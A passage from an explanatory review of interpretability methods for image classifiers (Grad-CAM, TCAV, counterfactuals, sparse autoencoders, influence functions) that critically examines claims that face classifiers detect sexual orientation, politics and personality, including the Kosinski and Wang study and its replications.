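Many heat maps of faces come from Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks. These networks pass small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly its pattern appears in each place. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps *Aₖ* from the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are the most complex, and gives each a weight:

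*wₖ* = the average of ∂*f*/∂*Aₖ* over all cells of the grid

heat map = ReLU(Σ *wₖAₖ*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the map shows only where the image contains patterns that, on average, raise the score. A map for "gay" could therefore omit a feature that strongly lowered the score.

The maps are also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth colours of a published map come from enlarging this grid. On a small portrait, one cell could include the edge of a lip, part of a moustache and some shadow.

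Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM's maps were faithful by comparing them with masking on 2,510 images. The rank correlation with masking was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 to 0.220 for three other methods, so they concluded that Grad-CAM was the most faithful of the four. However, 0.254 is a low correlation, so Grad-CAM and masking must often have disagreed about which parts of an image mattered most.

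### Where and what

Each map described so far marks a location in the image. If a map highlights the mouth, the model may be using the shape of the lips, lipstick, a smile, or the camera angle, which changes how the mouth looks. Although only lip shape is anatomy, lip shape and lipstick might both be described as "the face".

A classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to tell doctors from nurses shows that interpreting an explanation map can require other evidence. They used 250 images of each profession from a search engine. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned a gender stereotype. They were very likely right, but the maps alone would also have been consistent with a model that relied on age, glasses or surgical caps. The model's errors and the training images gave stronger evidence. The model labelled several female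 doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and in the training images 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of male nurses and female doctors, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

Single maps can also mislead because they vary from one photograph to the next. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, trained a gender classifier on celebrity photographs that they had selected so that 99% of the women and only 1% of the men wore lipstick. Grad-CAM maps for six random faces were inconsistent about the mouth. FaceX therefore combines the maps for a whole test set. It divides each photograph into 19 regions and accessories, such as hair, nose, upper lip, earrings and hat, and calculates for each region

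region score = Σ (heat × region mask) / Σ region mask

The mask is 1 for pixels inside the region and 0 elsewhere, so the score is the region's average heat. Dividing by area makes the scores of small regions such as lips comparable to those of large ones such as skin. FaceX then averages each region's scores over all photographs that contain it.

The lips ranked first for the lipstick classifier, and the mouth ranked first when Sarridis and colleagues planted smiling instead. Across 12 such experiments, the region with the planted cue had an average rank of 2.25. The method did less well on accessories. In gender classifiers with planted earrings or eyeglasses, those regions ranked fifth and sixth. In the eyeglasses experiment, the top regions were the eyes, eyebrows and nose, which lie behind the glasses or next to them. Someone who saw only that ranking could easily conclude that the classifier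 used facial structure. It may have done so, because planting a cue does not guarantee that the network will rely on it, as Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge.

According to Sarridis and colleagues, the region scores show where a model focuses but not what it focuses on there. A high score for hair, for instance, does not show that blond hair in particular matters. FaceX therefore also displays the image patches with the most heat in each region. For the classifiers with planted smiles, these patches clearly showed smiles.

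The patches help, but someone still has to interpret them. A patch with a red, smiling mouth shows colour, shape and expression. In the experiments, the researchers knew which feature the classifier was using because they had planted it. They also trained a gender classifier on the same celebrity collection without planting anything, and the lips again ranked first. When the training photographs came from FairFace, a collection balanced by gender and race, the lips ranked only 13th. Lipstick is a plausible reason, since it is strongly associated with women in the celebrity collection, but the ranking would look the same if the classifier were using the shape of the lips.

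*Knowing You at First Glance* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) illustrates the problem for personality. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on 568,675 photographs of 3,092 people to predict Myers-Briggs types, which sort people by four either/or choices such as thinking or feeling. The labels came from votes on a website, the Personality Database, so Chen and colleagues claim to predict only apparent personality, meaning the impression that people make. Even this claim is too strong if the voters knew these people from films and interviews, since their impressions would not have come from the face alone. The classifier's average AUC over the four choices was 0.74 for 216 people who were not in the training data.

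The researchers then made maps with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, combined them for each trait and compared the results. The maps for most pairs of traits correlated above 0.90, and those for the least similar pair, feeling and thinking, correlated at 0.84. Nearly all the heat fell on the eyes, nose and mouth, so the classifier used largely the same regions to reach opposite answers. A person shown the map for "thinking" would learn little about why the classifier chose "thinking" over "feeling".

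The correlations do not show that the classifier used the same evidence for every trait, either. Heat maps of aligned faces, combined over many people, will look alike whenever the middle of the face matters, even if the prediction of one trait depends on a smile and that of another on make-up. Chen and colleagues interpret the differences as shifts of emphasis within shared regions. They call the maps "model-level interpretability evidence" only, and say that the maps do not imply any real link between personality and facial appearance.

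Location matters less when a simpler model works from named measurements, such as head tilt or nose length. Shapley values can then divide the credit for a prediction among those measurements. For a network that works on raw pixels, other methods try to identify which visual features affected the prediction.

### Concept activation vectors

One approach is to test a named concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for this called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. To test for lipstick, a researcher would collect photographs that show lipstick and a set of random photographs, run both sets through the network, and record the activity at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activity. The concept vector *v* points at right angles to the boundary, towards the lipstick side.

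The next step measures what happens to the category's score when the activity *a* for a photograph shifts slightly in that direction:

sensitivity = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

Here *h* is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The TCAV score is the share of photographs in the category for which the sensitivity is positive. Even a random set of photographs yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

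In tests of two widely used image networks, the concept "red" mattered for fire engines and the concept "female" for aprons, although neither network had gender among its categories. In some cases 30 photographs per concept were enough.

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. Its score also counts how often the sensitivity is positive but ignores its size, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph gets a perfect score of 1. And a concept's vector can reflect whatever else the example photographs have in common. When Kim and colleagues used a "CEO" vector to sort images of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because of executives' suits and ties. Most people photographed in lipstick are women, so a lipstick vector may partly represent women. Kim and colleagues suggest comparing two related concepts directly. For lipstick, a researcher could replace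 the random photographs with photographs of women without lipstick.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an edited version of a photograph that reverses the classifier's answer. The aim is to find the smallest edit that does so:

minimise the distance between *x* and *x*′, so that *f*(*x*′) falls on the other side of the threshold

In the two-patch example, the edit would have to remove the cue from both patches, so it would reveal both. It would also show what had changed, such as the colour of the lips or the angle of the head.

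Without further restrictions, the smallest edit that changes a classifier's prediction is usually meaningless noise. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a picture of a cat and a dog, and the network then assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". Researchers therefore limit the search to realistic images, often with an image generator. But the generator has also learned correlations, so when it adds lipstick it may also soften the jaw.

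For this reason, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) avoided generators in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, which investigates why commercial gender classifiers made more errors on dark-skinned women. They changed only the skin tone in portraits of members of parliament, rather than searching for the smallest edit, and checked whether the prediction of IBM's classifier changed. Lightening the portraits of 212 dark-skinned women corrected the classification of five women with one editing method and nine with another. Darkening the portraits of 296 light-skinned women caused no errors with the first method and two with the second. They conclude that skin tone alone has a minimal effect.

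That is fair for the whole group but less so for the errors. The classifier was 82.5% accurate, so it had misclassified only about 37 of the 212 women. The more realistic of the two methods corrected nine of those errors, or about a quarter.

The researchers could not do the same for hair, because they knew of no way to change a hairstyle without changing anything else. Instead, they trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude hair, and these also did worse on dark-skinned women. The gap can therefore arise without hair, but this result doesn't show whether IBM's classifier used hair.

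Muthukumar and colleagues also searched for the smallest part of a face that would produce the same answer by itself. For women, the search kept the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up, and for men, the nose and forehead. Such a search can miss duplicate evidence. In the two-patch example, either patch is sufficient, so the search would keep one and omit the other.

### Sparse autoencoders

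A newer family of methods looks for concepts without asking the user to name them first. Single units inside a network often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate these mixtures. It takes the activity *h* of one layer, a list of numbers, and rewrites it as a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero. From *z* it then rebuilds the original activity as closely as possible:

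*z* = TopK(*W*(*h* − *b*) + *c*), *ĥ* = *Vz* + *b*

TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to minimise the squared difference between *h* and *ĥ*. Each entry of *z* is a candidate feature. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) applies this version to a model for detecting hazards on construction sites. It uses four times as many features as *h* has entries, with only 32 active at once.

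The training guarantees only that a few features can rebuild the layer's activity, so researchers usually guess what a feature means from the images that activate it most. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this may fail for features that do not correspond to one place in the image. A feature for lighting or image compression would probably be one of these. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), researchers instead switch on a feature while the model processes a blank white image, and have the attached language model describe the result.

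A feature can also be present without affecting the classifier's answer, so researchers have to switch it off and measure the change. Sharma (2026) did this for selected features of an aircraft classifier in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. Several features matched recognisable parts of an aircraft and affected the scores, but some still mixed different meanings, and their locations were only approximate. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) provides more general evidence that the features are useful, finding that they perform competitively on images unlike the training data. Sparse autoencoders are attractive for studying personal traits because they might reveal a cue that nobody had thought to test, provided someone recognises it.

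### Influential training photographs

The remaining family traces a prediction back to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how the error on one test photograph would change if a given training photograph had been missing. Retraining the network once for every photograph would take far too long, so they use an approximation from statistics:

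influence of *z* on the test photograph = −∇*L*(test) · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the error that training tries to reduce, and ∇*L* describes how that error changes with the network's weights. *H* measures how sharply the error over all the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. With *n* training photographs, removing photograph *z* changes the test error by roughly −1/*n* times its influence, so a researcher can rank the photographs by influence. In the sign convention of *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident in its prediction.

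The formula assumes that the error has a single smooth minimum, which is false for deep networks. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, which meets the assumption. They argue that the estimates remain informative for deep networks.

Estimating the influence of single photographs can also miss shortcuts, because a shortcut seldom depends on one photograph. In the collar example, removing one of the 450 white-collared people with the trait leaves 449, so each portrait may have little influence even if the classifier relies entirely on collars. Researchers would need to estimate the effect of removing the whole group, but the standard approximation can be poor for groups, as Basu, You and Feizi (2019) explain in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*. They propose a more complex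 formula and show that it is more accurate for linear models.

The researcher also has to work out what the top photographs in a ranking have in common. If they show twenty men in white collars, the men may also share a camera angle or an employer. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, advise starting both heat maps and training rankings from a photograph that contains the suspected cue. This requires the researcher to have a cue in mind already.

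## Did heat maps show that a sexual orientation classifier read faces?

Kosinski and Wang used a heat map to answer the most obvious objection to their result, that the classifier had picked up something other than faces. Their paper caused an uproar in September 2017 and appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2018. Two researchers have since rebuilt the classifier with new photographs, and one also covered the faces. Their results can be compared with the heat map.

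### How the classifier worked

The photographs came from public profiles on a US dating website. Kosinski and Wang used only pictures of white people aged 18 to 40, with a single unobstructed face looking almost straight at the camera. This left 35,326 images of 14,776 people, half of them gay and half heterosexual, judging by the sex of the partners they were looking for.

Kosinski and Wang used VGG-Face, an existing deep network that other researchers had trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities from 2.6 million photographs. Without its last layer, VGG-Face turns each photograph into 4,096 numbers, which are similar for different photographs of the same person. Kosinski and Wang condensed these to 500 numbers and entered them into a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They built separate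 models for men and women, and tested each on people outside its training data.

The classifier's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.91 for men and from 0.71 to 0.83 for women when it used five photographs per person instead of one. Averaging over five photographs reduces the effect of one-off features, such as an odd shadow. It also gives a better record of a person's habits, like wearing glasses, so the improvement could come from better information about faces, habits or both.

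Kosinski and Wang also recruited human judges through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The judges did much worse than the classifier, with AUCs of 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women. Kosinski and Wang concluded that faces hold more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive.

In their Calling Bullshit case study, Bergstrom and West object that the comparison with human judges was unfair, because the model had thousands of labelled examples to learn from and the judges had none. They also distinguish seeing a cue from knowing how to use it. A program that had learned blackjack would beat untrained players even if they all saw the same cards. Likewise, anyone can see a baseball cap or an eyebrow piercing, but few people know how much each should change their estimate or how to combine them. The comparison is therefore not evidence that the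 model detected features people cannot see.

### The masking test

To make their heat maps, Kosinski and Wang took 100 aligned images of men and 100 of women. They covered a square of 7 by 7 pixels in each image, recorded how much the predicted probability changed, and repeated this at 1,024 positions. VGG-Face takes images 224 pixels wide, so the squares form a 32 by 32 grid that covers the whole image once. Kosinski and Wang then averaged the size of the change at each position, ignoring its direction. The maps were red over the face and blue around it. In their notes, they write that the maps "clearly show" that the classifier focused on the face and ignored the background.

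The maps are reasonable evidence that something in the facial area affected the scores, because a classifier that responded only to the background would not produce them. But the classifier may also have used the background.

The classifier had less background to ignore because Kosinski and Wang had already cropped out most of what was behind the person, such as a beach or bedroom. But the crop was still loose. When Dawei Wang (2022) later copied it in *Where Do We Come From?*, a mask slightly larger than the average face covered only half of the image. The other half contained hair, some clothing and whatever was behind the head.

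Averaging over 100 images also biases the heat map towards the face. Because the images were aligned, the eyes and mouth are in nearly the same place in every one, while objects such as windows and lamps are not. If the classifier responded strongly to a bright window, the effect would appear at a different position in each photograph, and averaging would spread it thinly over the map.

The square is also too small to reveal cues spread across the image, because it covers only 49 of 50,176 pixels, about 0.1%. If a classifier used only overall brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), no single square could change its score much, and its map would be faint everywhere. In a typical photograph with an average brightness of 0.41, even a black square would lower the average by only 0.0004. In Dawei Wang's data, the photographs of gay and heterosexual men differed in brightness by nearly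 0.02, over 40 times as much. If a classifier used both brightness and a local cue in the face, the map would show the local cue in red, but the blue elsewhere would hide the effect of brightness. The map would also miss a duplicate cue, such as a pale wall on both sides of the head, because covering part of the wall would leave the rest visible.

Some of the red may also be unrelated to sexual orientation. VGG-Face learned to tell faces apart, so its 4,096 numbers presumably depend heavily on the eyes, nose and mouth. Any model built on those numbers, even one trained on meaningless labels, would probably react when a square covers an eye. A second map, made for a model trained on meaningless labels, would show how much of the pattern comes from VGG-Face.

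### Composite faces and "femininity"

Even a perfect map would not show what the classifier responded to within the face. Kosinski and Wang investigated this by averaging the faces the classifier ranked most and least likely to be gay. They describe the composite gay man as having a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair than the composite heterosexual man. The composite lesbian had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the composite heterosexual woman.

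But the composites also differed in ways unrelated to bone structure. Kosinski and Wang themselves point out that the lesbian composite had less eye make-up, a higher neckline and less of a smile. They also noticed a shadow on the foreheads of heterosexual men and lesbians, which they traced to baseball caps by looking through the individual photographs. Cropping had not removed these cues, so a heat map that highlighted the forehead could not show whether the classifier was using a large forehead or the absence of a cap.

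The composites also exaggerate the differences between the groups. Bergstrom and West note that each composite combines only the 100 most extreme faces, and each facial outline only the 500 most extreme. If nearly every man with a goatee were heterosexual, the heterosexual composite might have a goatee even though most heterosexual men do not. Bergstrom and West would have liked to see a control in which Kosinski and Wang split all the photographs into two random pools, trained a classifier to tell the pools apart and made composites from the faces it classified most confidently. They expect these composites to look nearly identical if the original differences are meaningful. That may be too optimistic, since sorting faces by any score will produce composites that differ in whatever features affect the score. The control would therefore be useful for showing how much of the original contrast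 comes from the sorting.

Kosinski and Wang also measured "facial femininity", using a model trained only to predict gender. On average, photographs of gay men scored as more feminine than those of heterosexual men, and photographs of lesbians scored as more masculine than those of heterosexual women. Kosinski and Wang took this as a sign that gay men and lesbians tend to have gender-atypical faces, as the prenatal hormone theory predicts.

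This measure can be criticized as circular. A model that learns to tell women's photographs from men's will use whatever differs between them, and in everyday photographs that includes make-up, hairstyle and smiling. A woman without make-up may get a lower femininity score regardless of the shape of her jaw. Calling the score "facial femininity" and then offering it as evidence about facial structure would assume that it measures facial structure, which is the point in dispute. Bergstrom and West similarly worry that make-up, lighting, hairstyle and camera angle readily influence the measure.

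Kosinski and Wang's argument about hormones is circular, because they use the classifier's results to support the theory and the theory to support the classifier. The femininity measure is technically not circular, because a model trained on gender has no information about sexual orientation and the result could have gone the other way. But if both the femininity score and the classifier respond to make-up, each will appear to confirm the other.

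Femininity also explains little of the classifier's success. The gender model's score ranked a gay man above a heterosexual man only 57% of the time, and the figure for women was 58%. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, 57% puts the two groups of men 0.25 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.24 for the full classifier.

Even a real difference in face shape would not show that hormones caused it. Bergstrom and West list other possible causes, including genes that affect both face and orientation, and differences in diet and exercise that alter the width of the face. They add that the study was a weak test of the hormone theory, because the theory's supporters could have blamed a negative result on the photographs.

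### Eyeshadow, glasses and camera angle

Two Google researchers and a Princeton psychologist instead asked people how they present themselves. For *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans with 77 yes/no questions, along with questions about gender and sexual orientation. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than heterosexual women. Gay men and women wore glasses more often, and more often liked how they looked in them. Men attracted only to women were 35% more likely than other men to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Among men under 31, they were 75% more likely.

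Some of these answers count against the hormonal explanations. Kosinski and Wang had suggested that lower exposure to male hormones before birth might explain the sparser facial hair of the gay composite. But the survey found a group of same-sex-attracted men in their 40s with as much facial hair as other men, which seems more likely to reflect fashion than hormones. Kosinski and Wang had also linked the darker skin of the heterosexual male composite to testosterone, but heterosexual men in the survey were 29% more likely to work outdoors, where they could tan.

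Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then built their own classifiers from the answers. Given a lesbian and a heterosexual woman, a rule based only on eyeshadow correctly identified which was which 63% of the time. A simple model that used seven questions about presentation, including make-up, hair length and glasses, was right 70% of the time. Kosinski and Wang's classifier was right 71% of the time for women, using one photograph of each. Height, a real physical difference between the groups, gave the right answer only 51% of the time.

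The survey shows that a score of 71% for women can be explained without facial structure, but not that the classifier used eyeshadow. This is because two models can perform equally well with different cues, and because one of the seven questions is about working outdoors, which a portrait shows only indirectly. The essay gives no comparable figure for men, for whom the classifier did considerably better.

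Training VGG-Face to recognise the same person in different pictures doesn't ensure that it ignores grooming. Kosinski and Wang answer worries about grooming by writing that the network was "specifically trained to focus on fixed facial features", but if an actor always wears a beard, the beard also helps a network recognise him. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite tests by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, who trained classifiers on VGG-Face's output. One distinguished happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time, and another picked out the faces turned to the right among 576 images without a mistake. The numbers that Kosinski and Wang used can evidently contain information about both smiles and head angle.

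Head angle might also account for the differences in jaws and foreheads. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that heterosexual men tend to take selfies from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller. The nostrils are more prominent in the heterosexual male composite than in the gay one, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not measure the angles.

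Kosinski and Wang also argue that dating photographs are not especially revealing, because the classifier did about as well on Facebook profile pictures. But people choose their Facebook pictures too. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human judges identified gay men from Facebook photographs with about 58% accuracy, but only 52% when the men's friends had posted the pictures.

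The authors also argue in their notes that human judges in past studies did no better on the dating photographs than on standardised laboratory portraits. But if the classifier detects cues that people miss, as the paper's main finding suggests, people's poor performance cannot show that the photographs contain no unusual cues.

### Replications with the face blurred or covered

Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, rebuilt the classifier for a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, using 20,910 dating photographs from many countries. The abstract reports accuracy of 68% for men and 77% for women, but these figures are AUCs for single photographs. Dawei Wang, then a doctoral student at Northwestern University and apparently unrelated to the original paper's Yilun Wang, followed the original procedure more closely, using 31,762 photographs of white users of a US site. The study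 is a chapter of Wang's dissertation and was also published as *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), in the same journal as the original paper.

Both researchers also trained models on photographs with most or all of the facial detail removed. The table gives the AUCs. Leuner's are for one photograph per person, while Dawei Wang's are for predictions averaged over all of a person's photographs.

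| Study | What the model received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuner | Whole cropped image | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| | Positions of facial landmarks only | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| | Image blurred to 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Dawei Wang | Whole cropped image | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| | Central half of the image covered | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| | All but a thin border covered | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| | Image blurred to a single colour | 0.56 | 0.53 |
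| | 12 ratings of expression, head angle, eyes and glasses | 0.55 | 0.61 |

In Leuner's data, classifiers predicted sexual orientation from images blurred to 25 coloured squares as well as they did from facial landmarks, and almost as well as from whole images. The blurred images have no visible nose or jaw, although they may still show hair colour, a beard, bright lipstick or roughly how much of the frame the face fills.

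However, Leuner's results have a serious weakness. The main website had too few gay users, so Leuner added one site for gay men and another for gay women. More than 90% of the gay users' photographs Leuner downloaded came from these two sites, while all the heterosexual users' photographs came from the main one. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising how each website processed its images, and Leuner mentions compression as a possible cue. Leuner also describes splitting the data at random, without any step to keep each person's photographs together. If pictures of the same person ended up in both the training and test data, a network designed to recognise individuals would have an unfair advantage. Dawei Wang avoided this problem by assigning people, not photographs, to the test groups.

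Some of Leuner's checks count against particular cues. The AUC was still 0.67 when equal shares of gay and heterosexual men had facial hair, and it was the same when Leuner balanced glasses, so neither cue can explain the result for men by itself. The up-and-down angle of the head had a correlation of only 0.03 with men's sexual orientation, which weakens the theory about selfies from below, at least in photographs already limited to small angles.

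Leuner goes too far in concluding that head pose is unrelated to sexual orientation. Among men, sideways head tilt had a correlation of 0.16 with orientation. If the two groups were equal in size and tilt were normally distributed within each, tilt alone would give an AUC of about 0.59.

Leuner also tested the models on selfies from the essay by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in which three people had changed their make-up, glasses, facial hair and camera angle. All three models gave the same label to both pictures of each person. Leuner calculates that the chance of this is 1 in 512 and describes the models as invariant to such changes. But the calculation assumes that the models would otherwise have labelled the pictures at random, and there were only six pictures, which Leuner admits had similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes. A model's score can also change a lot without changing the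 label.

The facial landmark results are a problem for the biological account. In the original study, the outline of the face was at least as informative as any other part, with an AUC of 0.75 for men. Kosinski and Wang rely on this in their defence, because people cannot easily change the shape of their jaw. Leuner found that the outline was among the least informative parts and that the eyes were the most informative for both sexes. Leuner's users were younger and more ethnically varied, which could explain some of the difference. Still, if the classifier had detected a general effect of hormones on the jaw, one would expect the jaw to be informative in both datasets.

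### What the background contained

Dawei Wang's test bears most directly on the heat map. Wang placed a rectangle over the centre of every image, rather than moving a small square around, and enlarged it in steps, training and testing a new model each time. With half the image covered, the models kept about 60% of their advantage over chance. They still beat chance when only 3.3% of the image remained, a frame about two pixels wide.

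The background was informative even within the crop, but this does not show that the original classifier used it. Each of Dawei Wang's models learned from covered images and could use only what was still visible, whereas a model with access to the whole face might give the edges little weight. The half-covered images may also have included some hair, ears or neck. Still, the test shows that the crop left useful information outside the face, and given how training works, it would be surprising if a classifier had made no use of it.

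Brightness was one of the cues. Gay men's photographs were on average brighter than heterosexual men's, and lesbians' were darker than heterosexual women's. In both cases, the background differed in the same direction as the face and by a similar amount. Testosterone may darken skin, but it does not affect the background. Dawei Wang suggests flash, photo filters, outdoor settings and differences in skin tone as possible explanations, perhaps in combination.

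*Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys, clones* (2017), a critique on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, had already raised the possibility of filters. Its biggest complaint was that Kosinski and Wang had not named the dating website. Kosinski told *The Economist* that this was deliberate. There may be good reasons for secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from checking how the site processed its pictures.

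Brightness and borders cannot account for the whole result. A single average colour gave AUCs of 0.56 and 0.53, little better than guessing. With only the border visible, the model classified just 54% of men and 53% of women correctly in evenly split groups, which is weak support for Dawei Wang's warning that covering or blurring a face may not protect people's privacy. The remaining signal could come from facial structure, grooming or other differences between the photographs, and none of these experiments separates them.

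### A dispute about the original data

*Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a later post on Gelman's blog, reports an analysis by anonymous researchers. Kosinski and Wang had balanced their groups by removing some users at random, which they said left 3,947 gay men and 3,441 lesbians. The anonymous researchers took the data online in March 2022, shuffled them five million times and repeated the removal after each shuffle. They never ended up with fewer than 3,994 gay men or 3,760 lesbians. In a February 2023 version of the data, the counts no longer varied but still did not match the published ones. After one reshuffle of that version, every AUC was below 0.57.

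The researchers conclude that someone must have put the data in order by hand. Gelman agrees that the published description of the dataset seems not quite right, but he doubts that manual ordering is the only possible explanation, and he had not run the code. The shared files also differ from the originals, because Kosinski and Wang had added noise and reordered the face vectors (the numbers from VGG-Face) to protect people's anonymity. If the reordering separated people from their own face vectors, that alone would make the AUC fall sharply. The allegation remains unverified, and even if true, it would not explain why two other researchers got AUCs well above 0.57 with different photographs.

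### Which claims hold up

The predictive claim is fairly well supported for photographs that people choose for dating sites. Classifiers using single photographs reached AUCs between 0.64 and 0.81 across the three datasets, and Kosinski and Wang can fairly list both later studies as successful replications of this predictive claim.

The heat map supports only a weaker version of the source claim than the one made. It suggests that some of the evidence was in the facial area, which also includes make-up, beards and the shadows of caps. As for the trait claim, photographs that people take and select themselves cannot show whether sexual orientation is related to the structure of the face. This is partly why the philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the case as an example of link uncertainty.

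The privacy warning depends on which cues the classifier used. Kosinski and Wang extend it to security cameras and government archives, where people do not choose the lighting, the filter or which photo is used. Glasses and beards would still be visible in these pictures, but much of what distinguishes one dating profile from another would not. Neither replication tested the classifier on such pictures.

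## What did explanations reveal about predictions of politics and personality?

After the study of sexual orientation, Kosinski applied much the same method to politics in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021). He used one profile picture each of 1,085,795 people in the US, Canada and the UK. Most of the pictures came from a dating website and the rest from Facebook. This time the face-recognition network VGGFace2 turned each picture into 2,048 numbers, and a logistic regression used them to separate self-described liberals from self-described conservatives.

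The classifier correctly distinguished the liberal from the conservative in 72% of pairs from the US dating site, an AUC of 0.72. People are right about 55% of the time in similar tasks. Liberals and conservatives also differ in age, gender and ethnicity, all of which are visible in a face, so Kosinski repeated the test with pairs matched on all three. Accuracy for the matched pairs was 69% according to the paper's abstract, and ranged from 65% to 71% across the separate samples.

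Each website supplied both liberals and conservatives, so the classifier can't have succeeded just by telling websites apart, as Leuner's might have. A version trained on the US dating site also ranked 71% of Facebook pairs correctly. But the task was easier than judging the general public, because Kosinski left out about half of the dating site's users, including everyone who chose "centrist" or did not know their political orientation.

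To find out what made the prediction possible, Kosinski used software to measure head orientation, emotional expression, glasses and facial hair, and tried to predict politics from these features alone. Among the Facebook users, predictions based on head orientation were right for 58% of liberal-conservative pairs, and those based on expression for 57%. Glasses and facial hair were barely better than guessing. All the features together reached 59%, compared with 73% for the full classifier. If each group's scores form a bell curve of the same width, the average liberal and conservative scores are 0.32 standard deviations apart for the combined features and 0.87 for the classifier. Kosinski concedes that better measurements of such changeable features might account for the whole result.

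This comparison also provides little information about the classifier itself. It identifies features that are associated with people's politics, but a classifier may not use a feature that would improve its predictions.

### Shirt collars in Danish election photographs

Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) make the same point in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, and they examined the classifier directly. They used portraits that candidates in Denmark's 2017 municipal elections had given to the national broadcaster, and labelled each candidate left-wing or right-wing by party.

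The researchers took several precautions against irrelevant cues. Red stands for the left in Denmark and blue for the right, so they converted the portraits to grey. They cropped each portrait to a small square around the face to keep clothes and backgrounds from affecting the result. They also excluded 118 candidates who did not look European, because these candidates belonged disproportionately to left-wing parties. Then they retrained an existing image network, separately for men and women, and averaged its Grad-CAM maps over the test portraits.

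The heatmaps highlighted almost only the face for women, but for men they also highlighted the shirt collar, which the square crop had not removed. The researchers cropped the men's portraits again to show only the face and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 61%, which matched the accuracy for women.

This is about as clear a success as heat maps have had in research on personal traits. The map exposed a cue that the researchers' precautions had missed, and retraining without it gave some evidence that the cue had helped the classifier. But a collar is easy to spot. It is in roughly the same place in every aligned portrait, so it still shows up after averaging, and anyone can see that it isn't part of the face. If the classifier had used facial expression or the angle of the head, the heat would have fallen on the face, where the researchers wanted it.

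The drop of four percentage points doesn't measure how heavily the first classifier relied on collars, because the retrained one could compensate with other cues. It is also imprecise, because the 15% of portraits set aside for testing probably included little more than 300 men, so four points is about a dozen people. The paper reports three total sample sizes (3,323 in the abstract, 3,233 in the introduction and 3,288 in the methods section), but differences that small would hardly change the results.

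Rasmussen and colleagues also ran the finished classifiers on members of the Danish parliament. Accuracy was 61% for women and 57% for men. They call this comparable to the original results, which is reasonable for women but overstates the similarity for men.

To find out which facial features the classifiers used, Rasmussen and colleagues compared features such as happiness and attractiveness with the classifiers' predictions, rather than with the candidates' actual politics. The happier Microsoft's expression software rated a face, the more likely the classifiers were to label it right-wing, with a correlation of 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women. The classifiers were also more likely to label women right-wing if another program rated them as more attractive (a correlation of 0.11), but there was no such link for men.

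These correlations are weak. Squaring them shows that men's smiles could account for about 3% of the variation in the predictions, women's smiles for about 2% and women's attractiveness for about 1%. The correlations also don't prove that the classifiers responded to smiles, since candidates who smile may differ from the others in other ways, such as how professional their portraits are. Editing a smile into or out of each portrait and running the classifier again would be a more direct test.

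Most of what the classifiers did therefore remained unexplained. Rasmussen and colleagues also could not explain why the eyes and mouth stood out more in the maps for women than in those for men. Smiling does not seem to account for the difference, since it was about as closely related to the predictions for men as for women.

### Politics under laboratory conditions

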